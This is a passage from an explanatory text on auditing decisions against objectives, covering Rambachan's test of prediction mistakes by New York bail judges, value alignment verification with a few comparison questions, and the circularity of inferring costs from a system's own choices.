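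Suppose the first judge releases some defendants with long criminal records, and 40% of them miss court. If the judge predicts accurately, the threshold must be at least 40%. But at most 25% of the detained defendants with short records would have missed court, so the threshold can't be above 25%. No pair of costs explains both decisions. The judge could have detained the same number of people and had fewer missed court dates by detaining more defendants with long records and fewer with short ones.

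Rambachan's condition for avoiding such a contradiction is

highest failure rate in any group of released defendants ≤ lowest upper bound for any group of detained defendants

It allows for anything else the judge noticed in court. If everyone the judge releases has a risk below 25%, given all that the judge knows, then the failure rate in any large group of them should also be below 25%.

The test lets the costs vary with some recorded characteristics, such as race and age, but assumes that the others affect only the judge's prediction. In the example, the length of a criminal record can change the risk of missing court but not how bad a missed court date is. Rambachan proves that without this kind of restriction, the judge's choices can always be justified as long as the detained defendants could have been at least as risky as the released ones. The restriction isn't enough by itself, because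 if nothing limits the failure rate among detained defendants, the judge might have known exactly who would miss court.

Rambachan tested the 25 New York judges who heard the most cases, over 243,000 in total, between November 2008 and November 2013. A machine-learning model sorted defendants into ten levels of risk using outcomes from cases that other judges had heard. After a correction for testing many judges at once, 20% to 32% of the judges failed the test, depending on which defendant characteristics could affect their preferences. The 20% figure allows preferences to vary with race and age. The largest contradictions all involved defendants in the two highest or two lowest risk levels. The failing judges acted as if these groups differed less in risk than they did. The published version (Rambachan, 2024) also reports a minimum of 20%.

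The test could still report a mistake where there was none if a judge had a priority that the data didn't record. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, give family circumstances as an example. Suppose parents of small children miss court more often, and a judge thinks it is worse to detain them. The judge may knowingly release riskier people in this group, and the test would record a mistake about risk. They also note that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so the results may not describe its courts today.

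Even when a judge makes identifiable mistakes, having an algorithm make all of that judge's decisions can worsen the outcome. When Rambachan simulated replacing judges found to make mistakes only for the highest-risk and lowest-risk defendants, the outcome was never worse, and for some ways of weighing detention against missed court dates it was up to 20% better. Replacing them for every defendant made the outcome up to 25% worse for some weightings. These percentages refer to the worst case allowed by the missing outcomes. One likely reason for the difference is that, for medium-risk defendants, judges learn useful information in court that the algorithm doesn't have.

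### Certifying a policy with a few questions

An auditor who already knows the intended objective may only want to check whether a system will act on it. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this check to a driving test and ask how few questions the test needs. They count a robot as aligned if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the human's, even if the two rewards differ.

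Suppose the hospital's patients come in only five kinds, with a 2%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of illness. The right decisions are to rule the illness out at 2%, defer at 20% and 40%, and diagnose at 60% and 80%. For each kind, the system has to prefer the right option to both of the others, which makes ten comparisons. Four are enough:

- At 2%, does it prefer ruling out to deferring?
- At 20%, does it prefer deferring to ruling out?
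- At 40%, does it prefer deferring to diagnosing?
- At 60%, does it prefer diagnosing to deferring?

If all four answers are yes, the other six follow. For example, if deferring is less than 20% as bad as missing an illness, it is also less than 40% as bad. Brown and colleagues generalise this method. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each comparison between a right and a wrong action limits the weights, and a standard calculation removes the limits that follow from the others. In a small grid world with a goal, plain ground and water, two questions were enough to certify any rational robot. The first tested whether it preferred reaching the goal to walking further, and the second whether it preferred walking on the ground to walking in the water.

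The certificate covers only the situations used to build the test. A system that gives a missed illness a penalty of 20 instead of 9 would pass the hospital's four questions. But if a new kind of patient had a 4% chance of illness, the system would defer, at a penalty of 0.5, even though ruling the illness out would carry an expected penalty of only 0.36 by the hospital's standards.

Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who sees a robot's whole policy in two specially built environments can check whether the robot is approximately aligned in every environment with the same states and reward. Amin and Singh's method for recovering an unknown reward needs more environments as the number of states grows. Checking a robot against a known reward is easier because the tester doesn't have to infer the reward.

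These guarantees assume that the robot is rational, that its reward uses the same features as the human's and that its answers reflect that reward. The self-reports in the diagnosis study give reason to doubt the last assumption for language models. Brown and colleagues show that observing actions instead of relying on answers can't certify exact alignment, because a robot that chooses correctly once may sometimes choose differently in the same state.

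The human's objective may also be unwritten. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues inferred it from the human's answers to comparison questions, then built a test from those answers. With a simulated human, one test used six of the 100 comparisons collected and classified every robot correctly. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

### Circularity

An objective fitted to a system's decisions will tend to make them look correct. Suppose system B has ruled out an illness in 100 patients, each with a 20% chance of having it. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and deferring has a loss of 0.5, an auditor who infers the objective from those decisions will find that a missed illness has a loss of at most 2.5. B has made no mistakes by that standard, but it has lost 130 by the hospital's. The more freely the auditor can adjust the objective, the more decisions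 it can justify. In the extreme case, a reward of 1 for whatever the system did justifies all of them.

One remedy is to fit the objective to some decisions and test it on others. This can reveal overfitting to the first set. It doesn't reveal a consistent error, because B will make the same mistake with the next 100 patients and the fitted costs will predict it. Predicting decisions made under changed conditions is a harder test, as the weak forecasts for the probability prompts showed. Even then, a perfect prediction would establish only what the system's priorities are. To call them wrong, the auditor needs a standard that doesn't come from the system's behaviour.

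Outside evidence can supply that standard, as the hospital's costs and New York's bail law do. It can also correct the record of what happened. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) checked the hearing records and arrest paperwork for a sample of bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, that its models couldn't explain. Every case in the sample involved a data error, charges from outside the county or a detail the judge had mentioned that wasn't in the dataset. An auditor with only the dataset might have called these decisions mistakes, or invented a strange priority to explain them. But reading files is slow, and the reasons a judge gives in a hearing may not be the ones that decided the case.

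The auditor can also keep a set of plausible objectives and condemn a decision only if it is wrong under all of them. Suppose the hospital's doctors disagree about the cost of a missed illness, putting it anywhere from 5 to 15. Ruling out the illness when its probability is 20% is then wrong at every cost in that range, with a regret of between 0.5 and 2.5. Ruling it out at 7% is right if the cost is 5 but wrong if it is 15, so the auditor should leave that decision to the doctors.

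Rambachan's test uses a much larger set, so the mistakes it identifies are hard to dismiss, but it also lets many questionable decisions pass. A judge who accurately predicted risk and detained everyone with more than a 5% chance of missing court would pass, because those decisions make sense if a missed court date is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary detention. The test can't show whether New Yorkers would accept that ratio.
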